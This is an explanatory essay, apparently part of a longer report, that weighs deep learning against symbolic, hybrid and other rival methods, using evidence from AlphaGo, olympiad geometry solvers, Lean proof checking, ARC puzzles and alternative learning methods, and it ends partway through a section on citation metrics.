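In Go, a player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program has to choose which lines of play to examine. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of network that AlphaGo used for this. The policy network learned from 30 million positions in human games to predict an expert's next move, and was right 57% of the time. The value network learned to predict the winner from a given position, using games the program had played against itself.

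The tree search runs thousands of simulations from the current position. At each step, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + P/(1 + N)

Leaving out a scaling factor, the search picks the move with the highest score, Q + P/(1 + N). Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N is how often the search has tried it. Suppose P is 0.4 for one move and 0.1 for another, and both start with Q = 0. The search tries the first move. If two tries give it an average result of −0.05, its score falls to −0.05 + 0.4/3, or about 0.08, so the search tries the second move, which still scores 0.1. The network's probability therefore matters most at the start, and the results gradually replace it.

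At the end of each line, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out, in which a much simpler program finishes the game. After all the simulations, AlphaGo makes the move it has tried most often.

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions with different parts missing, all on the same computer with five seconds per move.

| Version | Elo rating |
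|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without the quick play-outs | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network with no search | 1517 |
| Search with neither network | 1457 |

The search without networks and the policy network without search were about equally strong, and both were more than 1,300 points weaker than the complete program. The program's strength depended on both the networks and the search, but these figures cannot be used to divide the credit between them. Removing either one eliminates nearly all of the improvement from combining them, so the two losses add up to far more than the total improvement.

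The tournament also understated the strength of search, because AlphaGo was not designed to run without its networks. Crazy Stone, a commercial program designed to use tree search without deep networks, had a rating of 1929, well above AlphaGo's search alone. The gap between Crazy Stone and the full AlphaGo is a better measure of what deep learning added to computer Go. That gap is still 961 points, or odds of about 250 to 1 in AlphaGo's favor.

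*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a later version that used a single network and learned entirely by playing against itself. Without search, the network had a rating of 3055, close to the 3144 of the complete system that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Taken alone, this result might suggest that search had become unnecessary.

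But the network had learned from search. For every move of its practice games in its first training run, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations, which usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to predict the move that ranked highest in the search. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Removing the search after training therefore leaves everything the network learned from it. Search during the game still helped greatly, raising AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5185.

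### Thirty geometry problems

Geometry is a better test of which methods deserve credit, because several teams have tried different ones on the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a deduction engine. The engine applies a fixed list of geometric rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until it finds nothing new. It also turns statements about angles and lengths into equations and solves them. But some proofs need a point that is not in the original figure, and the engine cannot add one.

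Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* uses the simple example of proving that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. Once D, the midpoint of BC, is added, the engine can complete the proof, because triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides and therefore matching angles. In AlphaGeometry, the language model suggests such points, and the engine tries again after each suggestion. Finding these points is typically the hardest part of a competition proof, according to *Euclid-Omni* (2026), which describes a later hybrid system.

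The language model learned to suggest points from 100 million artificial examples. As in AlphaGo Zero, the symbolic part of the system, here the deduction engine, supplied the training data. Google DeepMind generated random figures and had the engine deduce facts about them. When the proof of a fact used a point that wasn't needed to state the fact, the model learned to predict that point.

The oldest rival is Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. It turns geometry into algebra. To prove, for example, that any point on a circle makes a right angle with the ends of a diameter, we can put the ends at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and call the point (x, y). The point is on the circle when x² + y² − 1 = 0, and the angle is right when (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. The second equation multiplies out to the first, so the theorem is true. In harder problems, the program eliminates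 variables one at a time and checks that the remainder is zero. The method doesn't require adding cleverly chosen points to the diagram, but its proofs are pages of algebra.

The AlphaGeometry paper reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, ran it again and solved 15, including two that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. Fourteen of the 15 took under five seconds each on a laptop. Four of the unsolved problems could not be expressed in the software they used. The original comparison had therefore used a weak baseline, as many deep learning papers do.

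Duan, Liang and colleagues then replaced the language model with much simpler methods in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025). They rewrote the deduction engine to run about 20 times faster, and it solved 25 problems when they had it add points at random. Their full system, HAGeo, solved 28 without a neural network. It measures an accurate drawing of the figure to find points that are likely to matter, such as one where three lines happen to meet.

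| Method | Neural network? | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as first reported | No | 10 |
| Wu's method, as rerun by Sinha and colleagues | No | 15 |
| Deduction engine alone | No | 15 |
| Deduction engine with fixed rules for adding points | No | 18 |
| Deduction engine and Wu's method | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 24 |
| Faster engine with random points | No | 25 |
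| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Yes | 26 or 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

AlphaGeometry's developers claimed it solved 25 problems, but Duan and colleagues found a mistake in one of the proofs. The mistake could also reduce the 27 reported for AlphaGeometry with Wu's method, unless Wu's method solves the same problem. Gold medallists solved an average of 25.9.

Without its language model, AlphaGeometry's score drops from 24 to about 15, so the network seems to deserve credit for nine problems. But when Duan and colleagues replaced the model with random guesses and used a faster engine, the score did not drop. Their result shows that solving 24 of these problems does not require a neural network. It does not show that random points are as good as the network's, because they changed the engine and the choice of points together. With the faster engine, AlphaGeometry's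 network might have solved 28 problems too.

Thirty problems are also too few to rank methods whose scores differ by only one or two problems. Duan and colleagues collected 409 more, each rated for difficulty by users of a mathematics app, and ran AlphaGeometry on them with its search narrowed to fit a 64-core computer and their time limits. AlphaGeometry solved 43% and HAGeo solved 64% with a similar number of attempts. A method using random points solved 50%. AlphaGeometry solved none of the 22 hardest problems, and HAGeo solved two when it had four times as many attempts.

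Networks regained the lead with AlphaGeometry2, which solved all 30 of the original problems, but much of its improvement came from the symbolic side. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for AlphaGeometry. Its formal language could express 88% of those problems, up from 66%. AlphaGeometry had solved about 82% of the problems it could express. At that rate, the richer language alone would have raised its total to 72%, which is 18 of the 30 percentage points gained, provided that the newly expressible problems were no harder than the rest. A faster engine and a better language model presumably account for the other 12.

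Language models alone were far behind at first. In February 2025, InfoQ reported that OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Thinking could not solve any of the problems. Five months later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved that year's olympiad geometry problem in ordinary language, with no geometry engine. HAGeo also solved it, in under 20 seconds. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes another system entered for the same olympiad, in which a network again proposed points and an engine made the deductions. Olympiad geometry is therefore weak evidence that AI needs hybrids, since neural networks and deduction engines can each now do a lot of it alone.

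### Language models and proof checkers

Unlike geometry engines, Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker, can handle almost any branch of mathematics. Its core is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a language model might write that if m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b). Lean would accept this. If the model wrote m + n = 2ab instead, Lean would return an error and the model could try again.

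Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% of them (roughly 325) came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. A checker catches such errors in any proof written out fully for it, which is a strong reason to want the other 55% in that form. But the model evidently did not need to produce checkable code to do research mathematics.

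Proof checking may have a larger effect on software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify one operating-system kernel, seL4, but the new proofs cover narrower properties. For example, the proofs for a library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

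In this work, it is fairly easy to tell what the language model and the proof checker each contribute. Proof checkers had existed for decades, but few people could spare the labour of writing proofs for them. The language model now writes those proofs. Without the checker, users would have to decide whether to believe a language model's 123 arguments that their software is safe.

### Who deserves the credit?

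According to Scientific American, Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic AI, and tends to say that events are now proving him right. Defenders of deep learning can reply that tree search and proof checkers are old tools, and that neural networks made the recent advances possible.

Marcus and his opponents can both be right, because they are answering different questions. Marcus asks what a system needs in order to work. Removing a part is the right test of that, and AlphaGo supports him. Even AlphaGo Zero's much better network gained more than 2,000 points from search. His opponents ask what changed, so they need to compare each system with the best earlier one. Networks were the main change in Go and in proof writing, while in poker it was a better search algorithm. In geometry it was a mixture, because AlphaGeometry's developers added both a network and the equation-solving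 part of the deduction engine.

Neither comparison shows what future systems will need. A part may be necessary today because nobody has built a good substitute. AlphaGeometry's language model seemed necessary until Duan and colleagues tried random points in its place. A symbolic part could also become replaceable if networks learn to do its job. The case for keeping a proof checker is stronger, because it lets readers verify a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. A better network would make fewer mistakes, but readers would still want a way to find them.

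Hybrids also face a technical objection. Scientific American reports that Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Gradient descent needs a useful slope for each weight, and a logical rule usually provides none, since its answer stays the same until it suddenly flips. The successful systems avoided this problem by not sending gradients through the symbolic part. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to imitate the results of search, and AlphaGeometry's learned from examples made with the deduction engine.

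Some hybrids also need much less data. Jiayuan Mao, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a system that answers questions about pictures, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network recognises the objects, and a symbolic program works out how they are related. Mao told Scientific American that a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needed a tenth of that and reached 92% with only 7,000. This is a good reason to use a hybrid when data are scarce and the relations are easy to state as rules. It is little evidence for using one on tasks such as summarising a report, for which nobody knows how to write the rules.

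For a long time, the hard part of building a hybrid was translating ordinary language into symbols. In 2023, Marcus and Doug Lenat described asking GPT-3 to translate a question into the formal language of Cyc, Lenat's common-sense database. The question was about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The output looked plausible, but one line meant that the date was touching the object. Duan and colleagues used a later model, GPT-4o, to translate olympiad problems into their geometry language, and fewer than 20% of its translations passed an automatic check. People had to correct the rest. The language models that now write Lean proofs are far better at this sort of translation, so progress in deep learning has made symbolic tools more useful.

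## Which other ways of learning are proposed as rivals?

Most proposed rivals to deep learning are designed to learn from far fewer examples or without gradient descent. Several work well on narrow problems, but none works on nearly as wide a range of problems as deep learning, and some of the most successful now rely on language models for part of the work. The most publicized alternatives, such as Yann LeCun's world models, are mostly new kinds of deep learning.

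### Learning a letter from one example

Someone who sees a single letter of an unfamiliar alphabet can usually recognise it in other people's handwriting and draw it. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) described a program that could do both in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. Their method, Bayesian program learning, treats a letter as a small program for drawing it. The program fixes the number of strokes, the short pen movements within each stroke, and where each stroke starts in relation to the others. Running it adds some random wobble, so the result varies as handwriting does. The probability of a letter ψ, one particular drawing θ and the resulting image I is

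P(ψ) · P(θ | ψ) · P(I | θ)

The first factor is higher for letters made of strokes that are common in other alphabets. The second covers how much drawings of the same letter vary, and the third covers how the ink lands on the page.

To compare two images, the computer searches for the most probable drawing programs for the first, then adjusts them to fit the second. For example, a program for T might draw a bar and then a vertical stroke down from its middle. Small adjustments can make it fit a slanted T but not a plus sign, because a plus sign's vertical stroke starts above the bar.

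In the main test, people and computers saw one letter and had to find it among 20 from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and the program 3.3%. An ordinary convolutional network was wrong 13.5% of the time, and a network designed to compare pairs of images was wrong 8.0% of the time. The program also drew new examples of letters, and judges could tell these from human drawings only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

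The program had one advantage in the comparison, because it was trained on recordings of pen strokes as well as images, while the networks were trained only on images. But it also needed much less training data. When the researchers cut the training set from 30 alphabets to five, the program's error rate rose only to about 4%, while the convolutional network's rose to about 23%.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed later progress in *The Omniglot challenge*, named after their collection of letters. Networks had improved, but mainly on easier versions of the test. One network had an error rate of 13.7% on the original test, and 4.0% when it had extra training letters and the 20 choices came from different alphabets. Another had an error rate of 1.5% with choices from the same alphabet, after training on many rotated and distorted letters. Nobody had built a new system that attempted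 all five of the original tasks, which included splitting a letter into strokes and inventing new letters in the style of an alphabet.

Two years later, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) reported a network that beat the Bayesian program at recognition, scoring 97.5% on the original test against the program's 96.7%. The network used attention to match parts of two images. When trained on only five alphabets, it scored 79%, against the program's 95.8%. A simple change, adding rotated copies of the training letters, raised its score to 95.1% and closed most of the gap.

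Drawing new examples did not need such an elaborate method either. The method in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) matched the Bayesian program at this task without any training alphabets, although it was worse at recognition.

Brenden Lake has since become more optimistic about networks. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that large networks now combine familiar ideas in new ways and learn from a few examples, abilities that researchers used to explain by symbols in the mind. They attribute this partly to meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many small learning problems until it becomes good at learning. (TabPFN is trained in a similar way on artificial tables.) They concede that language models still need far more text than people, who learn a language from an estimated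 10 to 100 million words.

The main obstacle for Bayesian program learning is that somebody has to describe how the data arise. People can do this for pen strokes, but nobody knows how to write a comparable program for photographs or conversations. Even where programs describe the data naturally, the search for good ones can be enormous.

Joshua Tenenbaum, another of the original authors, now uses language models to shorten that search. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose hypotheses, each written as an English description and a Python program. The system then uses Bayes' rule to favour short hypotheses that fit the examples. As new examples arrive, it drops the unlikely hypotheses and has the language model revise the others. For instance, it might favour "numbers around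 30" when the examples are 30, 31 and 33, but it has to reconsider when 24 and 21 are added.

The team tested this on 250 small algorithms for changing lists of numbers. With five proposals at a time, the system predicted which algorithms people would find difficult far better than an older symbolic search that tried up to 500,000 programs. This test measures how closely a system resembles people, not how well it solves problems. The language model failed without the Bayesian part, but the researchers chose not to use models with extra training in reasoning, so the failure provides little evidence about the best current models.

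### Program search and Chollet's puzzles

Searching for programs by brute force quickly becomes impossible as the programs get longer. A language with 20 operations has 20<sup>10</sup>, or about ten trillion, possible sequences of ten operations. If the searcher has already packaged five useful combinations as new operations, the same program might need only three steps, and there are 25<sup>3</sup>, or 15,625, possible sequences of that length.

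*DreamCoder* (2020) automates this packaging. The system first solves the problems it can, then finds pieces that recur in its solutions and adds them to its language. It also invents practice problems by generating random programs, and trains a neural network on them to predict which operations a new problem will need. It is therefore a hybrid system. Its developers applied it to eight kinds of problem, but people still have to choose a suitable starting language for each.

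François Chollet makes the best-known case for program search. He argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it by adding training data. He cares more about how efficiently a system learns new skills. He thinks neural networks suit perception, where similar inputs usually have similar answers, but that exact rules are better written as programs, which can work on new cases after only a few examples. He proposes using a neural network to guide a search through possible programs, and co-founded a company, Ndea, to develop this approach.

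Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test for this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to keep only the least common colour. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the best entries in the 2020 competition were mostly programs that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. But *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, puts the best early score below 20%.

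Scores rose quickly once language models wrote the candidate programs. In 2024, Redwood Research got 50% by having GPT-4o write many of them. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes two later systems that evolved their solutions by keeping the best candidates and asking a language model to improve them. Jeremy Berman's system wrote its candidate rules in English instead of Python. Eric Pang's built up a library of programs, as DreamCoder does, and cost less than half as much per puzzle as Berman's.

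| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best early system, no language model | Under 20% | – |
| GPT-4o writing many programs, 2024 | 50% | – |
| Pang's program library, 2025 | 77.1% | 26.0% |
| Berman's evolved instructions, 2025 | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | – | 54.2% |
| Winner of ARC Prize 2026 | – | 91.25% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles and very different computing budgets. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version, designed to be more resistant to brute-force search. The survey described the big drop in scores from the first version to the second as a sign of "fundamental compositional limitations" shared by every approach. Less than a year later, four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Their systems all had to run offline on limited hardware.

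One top-ranked entry now uses a language model for program search. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system in which copies of a 176-billion-parameter language model separately write and test programs, and another step inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, using four modest GPUs for twelve hours. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design and training choices.

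In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model helps with the search. They started with correct programs for ARC puzzles and looked for small changes that would reproduce people's wrong answers. Trying every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million changes, reproduced 26% of the wrong answers. A language model that proposed changes to a few lines at a time reproduced 52%. This task is easier than solving a puzzle because the search starts from a correct program, but the result shows why researchers no longer search without guidance.

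ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. At release, the best language model scored 0.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, or 99.9% when software preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model wrote down each game's rules in logical form and invented a shorthand for planning its moves.

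Chollet was right that writing explicit rules and testing them is a good way to solve unfamiliar puzzles. But the results don't make program search look like much of a rival to deep learning, because a neural network now writes the rules. Tufa Labs, whose agent later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, credited an earlier version's gains to better base models and the use of images, and found that hand-crafted tools made that version worse, as ARC Prize noted. Deep learning also hasn't met Chollet's standard of efficiency in every sense. Astra learned the games in few moves, but only after an enormous amount of training, and the 99.9% run cost about $19,000.

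### Evolution without gradients

Evolutionary search needs a score for each candidate solution but no gradient. NASA used it to design an oddly bent antenna that flew on its Space Technology 5 satellites in 2006. The method works best when there are few settings to adjust or each trial takes little computation.

A version called evolution strategies can also train networks. It makes N copies of the weights w, adds a different random change ε<sub>i</sub> to each, and moves the weights towards the changes that did well:

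w ← w + (α/N) · Σ<sub>i</sub> R<sub>i</sub>ε<sub>i</sub>

Here R<sub>i</sub> is a copy's score minus the average score, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose one weight rose by 0.1 in a copy that solved 60 puzzles and fell by 0.1 in a copy that solved 50. The average is 55, so the relative scores are 5 and −5. The sum is 5 × 0.1 + (−5) × (−0.1) = 1, so the weight goes up.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used evolution to tune language models of up to eight billion parameters, with only 30 altered copies of the model per step. Training a network with billions of weights had seemed to require a huge number of copies, because evolution changes all the weights at once and gets just one score from each trial, while backpropagation gives a separate slope for every weight. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, evolution worked better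 than standard reinforcement learning.

Those models had already learned from trillions of tokens by gradient descent. After pretraining, many small changes to a model's weights would probably improve it, so trying a few random ones is enough to find a good direction. Starting from random weights would be much harder. For now, evolution is a possible replacement for one late stage of deep learning.

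Evolution can also improve programs instead of weights. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test scores the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needed.

### Kernel methods that learn what matters

An ordinary kernel method uses a fixed measure of similarity, so it will predict house prices badly if irrelevant columns in the data make similar houses look different. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024, *Science*) removed this limitation with recursive feature machines.

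The machine first makes predictions with an ordinary kernel. It then calculates the slope of its prediction f with respect to every input, and combines the slopes for all n training examples in a table:

M = (1/n) · Σ<sub>i</sub> ∇f(x<sub>i</sub>) ∇f(x<sub>i</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

It uses M to redefine the distance between two examples x and z as √((x − z)<sup>T</sup>M(x − z)), retrains the kernel method, and repeats. Suppose the predicted price of a house changes by 3 for each extra room and by 0.1 for each increase of one in the last digit of its owner's phone number. A difference of one room then counts 30 times as much as a difference of one in that digit, so the phone number should matter little in the next round.

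The researchers also found that the features inside trained networks closely match a table calculated this way. If they are right, recursive feature machines reproduce an important part of what deep learning does, without layers or backpropagation. On 121 mostly small tabular datasets, recursive feature machines were more accurate on average than the other methods compared, including neural networks and random forests.

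In 2025, some of the same researchers introduced xRFM, which uses a decision tree to split large tables and trains a separate machine on each part. It had the best results of more than 30 methods across 100 datasets with numerical answers, ahead of boosted trees and the version of TabPFN available then. TabPFN has since improved a great deal.

The main obstacle for kernel methods is the amount of computation, because ten times as much data requires a hundred times as many comparisons between training examples. Splitting the data reduces this problem for tabular data. For language, nobody has shown that a kernel method can replace a large network. The group's best-known work on language uses recursive feature machines to find and control concepts inside existing language models.

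### An agent that expects objects

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games without a neural network. VERSES, the company that developed AXIOM, also sells it.

The agent assumes from the start that the screen shows objects that move in simple ways and sometimes affect each other. One part of it groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types. A third describes motion as a series of straight-line patterns, such as a ball falling and then bouncing. The last part learns when objects change their motion or bring a reward, for instance when the ball touches the player. If no existing pattern explains what happens, the agent adds a new one, and every 500 frames it tries to merge patterns that are nearly the same. It plans by predicting the results of different actions, and favours those that should bring rewards or reduce its uncertainty.

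VERSES compared AXIOM with two deep learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games, giving each agent 10,000 moves to learn each game. VERSES reports that AXIOM did better than both or about as well in every game. By average score, it won six games, tied for first in two, and came behind a rival in the other two. Some wins were large. In Hunt, AXIOM scored 206, while the others scored 4 and 6.

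AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It learns from each move in 18 milliseconds, but planning takes another 252 to 534 milliseconds. In total, it is faster than DreamerV3 and two to four times slower than BBF.

AXIOM's developers created the games themselves, using single-colour shapes that suit an agent built to look for objects. This was a reasonable way to test fast learning, but it gave AXIOM a head start, and the rival agents improved with more practice. The developers say the main limit is the assumptions they built in by hand, and they leave Atari games and Minecraft for future work. The results show that such assumptions can save a lot of practice in a simple world, but an outside team still needs to test AXIOM on games its developers did not design.

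### Networks that fire like brain cells

In an ordinary network, every neuron passes on a number at each step. A neuron in a spiking network builds up a charge and sends a signal, called a spike, only when the charge passes a threshold. On a suitable chip, a silent neuron uses very little energy, and processing a spike takes only an addition, whereas an ordinary network needs a multiplication and an addition for each signal.

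On an older type of chip that researchers often use for energy estimates, a multiplication and an addition together use about 4.6 picojoules, and an addition alone uses about 0.9. If a spiking network runs for four steps and a fifth of its neurons fire in each, every connection needs 0.8 additions on average. That uses about 0.72 picojoules per connection, less than a sixth of what an ordinary network uses.

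This leaves out the energy needed to move data in and out of memory. In *Reconsidering the energy efficiency of spiking neural networks* (2024), Yan, Bai and Wong included that energy and compared spiking networks with ordinary ones that use equally coarse numbers. They found that a spiking network running for five to ten steps typically saves energy only if fewer than about 6.4% of its neurons fire at each step. The network in the example would not meet this condition.

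Accuracy is no longer the main problem for spiking networks. A spiking Transformer by Yao, Li and colleagues reached 86.2% on ImageNet, similar to good ordinary networks of its size. But such networks have many layers and learn by approximate gradient descent, so they are deep learning too. If they succeed, they will mostly change the chips that deep learning runs on. They are also a clear case of Hooker's hardware lottery, since few people have a chip that would make them worthwhile.

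### New plans for deep learning

LeCun argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because text contains too little about how the physical world works. He also thinks it is a mistake to try to predict every detail. A network can't predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and doesn't need to. He proposes training a network to turn a scene into a compact summary, and to predict the summary of what comes next. An agent could use such a world model to predict the results of its possible actions and choose the best one.

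LeCun's former team at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) this way on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65–80% of attempts. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), LeCun and others described a much smaller version that trains on one GPU within a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, and did about as well on simple control tasks. These results are promising for robots, but both systems are still many-layered networks trained by gradient descent.

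In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people cannot take AI far beyond what people know, and that high-quality human data is running out. They want agents to learn continually from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and then produced 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

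This proposal concerns where data should come from and leaves open what kind of system learns from them. AlphaProof combines a neural network with search. Sutton does think current training methods have a serious flaw. In 2024, he and his colleagues showed in *Nature* that networks trained on one task after another gradually lose their ability to learn. They also showed that a modification to deep learning, regularly resetting a few little-used neurons, prevents this loss.

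LeCun and Silver have each founded a company to pursue these ideas, and each company raised about $1 billion in 2026. That year's results on ARC-AGI-3 support part of what Silver and Sutton say, since agents had to learn each game by playing it. But they also show that a model can learn this way without changing its weights. Frieder's agents tested ideas about the rules in short bursts of moves and saved the confirmed rules, failed ideas and useful code in files. It is much less certain whether such files would be enough for an agent that has to keep learning for years.

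A third group wants to replace the Transformer. Standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Designs such as Mamba (2023) instead keep a running summary of fixed size. The company Pathway departs further from the Transformer with BDH, a model of 150 million parameters. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that Transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience", and that reasoning shouldn't have to take place in words. An interview with a chief executive is weak evidence that her company's model is better. But small networks have done surprisingly well on Chollet's puzzles, so language models are not the only kind of network worth studying. One network with seven million parameters scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and one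 with 76 million, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2.

### How the candidates compare

| Method | Data needed | Computing cost | Range of tasks | Do gains continue with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program learning | One example, plus a few alphabets | A new search for each image | Handwritten letters | Little gain from 5 to 30 alphabets |
| Program search without language models | A few examples | Grows exponentially with program length | Short, exact rules | Slowly |
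| Program search with language models | A few examples, after huge pretraining | Moderate to high | Problems with answers a program can check | Yes, as the language models improve |
| Evolutionary search | A score for each trial | Many trials | Designs, programs, tuning networks | Unclear when starting from random weights |
| Recursive feature machines | Modest tables | Grows with the square of the data, unless split | Mostly tables | Up to large tables; unknown beyond |
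| AXIOM | 10,000 moves | Small model, slow planning | Simple games with objects | Unknown |
| Spiking networks | Similar to ordinary networks | Lower only with few spikes and suitable chips | Many of the same tasks as ordinary networks | So far, yes |

The methods that need the least data can learn from so little mostly because people have built knowledge about the problem into them, which also narrows the range of tasks they can handle. Large networks get much of the same benefit from pretraining, which is expensive but can be reused for thousands of tasks. Building in knowledge is cheaper for one small problem with a known structure, while pretraining is usually cheaper for a company that wants a single system to handle many problems.

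People learn language from a small amount of text, which suggests that a much more efficient method is possible. But no rival in the table has learned to hold a conversation from 100 million words either, so human learning is a reason to look for new methods rather than evidence for any of these rivals.

GESDA's *Alternative AI*, an overview of the field by a Geneva science foundation, says that the alternatives are likely to become "intellectual backwaters" if scaling keeps working. If scaling hits fundamental barriers, it says, the best systems will probably combine many kinds of algorithm. Some successful systems already do this, even though scaling has continued to work. The "backwaters" prediction may also be too pessimistic about specialised methods that need little computing power, which can be useful without competing with a language model. A rival meant to replace deep learning has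 to meet a higher standard, and the unknowns in the last column are the most important gap in the evidence. AXIOM's developers could begin to fill in theirs by plotting how its score on harder games changes with more practice and computing power.

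## What do citations, benchmarks and real-world use say about a research direction?

Deep learning does well on the three usual measures of a research direction: citations, benchmark scores and real-world use. Citations mostly show where researchers already work. Benchmarks are better evidence because they tend to rank methods correctly, but most leaderboards don't account for data and cost, which helps methods that scale. Real-world use has grown quickly, though its effect on profits and productivity is still hard to see. All three measure what a whole field has already achieved, which can be a poor guide to what one more researcher would add.

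### Citations

An author may cite a paper to build on it, criticise it or satisfy a reviewer. Citation counts therefore measure attention, which depends partly on how fast a field is growing.

Deep learning papers would get more citations than papers in a static field even if they were no more useful, because their field is growing. Suppose every paper cites 30 of the previous year's papers in its own field. If the field publishes the same number of papers every year, the average paper gets 30 citations, however large the field is. If the field grows by 30% a year, 1,300 new papers cite last year's 1,000, and the average rises to 39. The five AI conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban counted grew at about that rate from 2017 to 2025.

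The most-cited papers also benefit from the size of their field. Suppose a deep learning paper gets 900 citations in a year and a paper on probabilistic models gets 120. If deep learning papers cite their own field 300,000 times that year and papers on probabilistic models cite theirs 6,000 times, the deep learning paper has 0.3% of its field's citations and the probabilistic models paper has 2%. Adjusted for field size, the probabilistic models paper is cited almost seven times as much as the deep learning paper, though its raw count is less than a seventh as large.

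The reversed ranking is not necessarily right, because ten people who cite only each other would also rank very high. It also depends on where someone draws the boundary of a field. If the probabilistic paper counts as part of a larger field with 150,000 citations, its share falls to 0.08%, and the deep learning paper is ahead again.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that the most-cited papers receive a larger share of citations in larger fields. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%.

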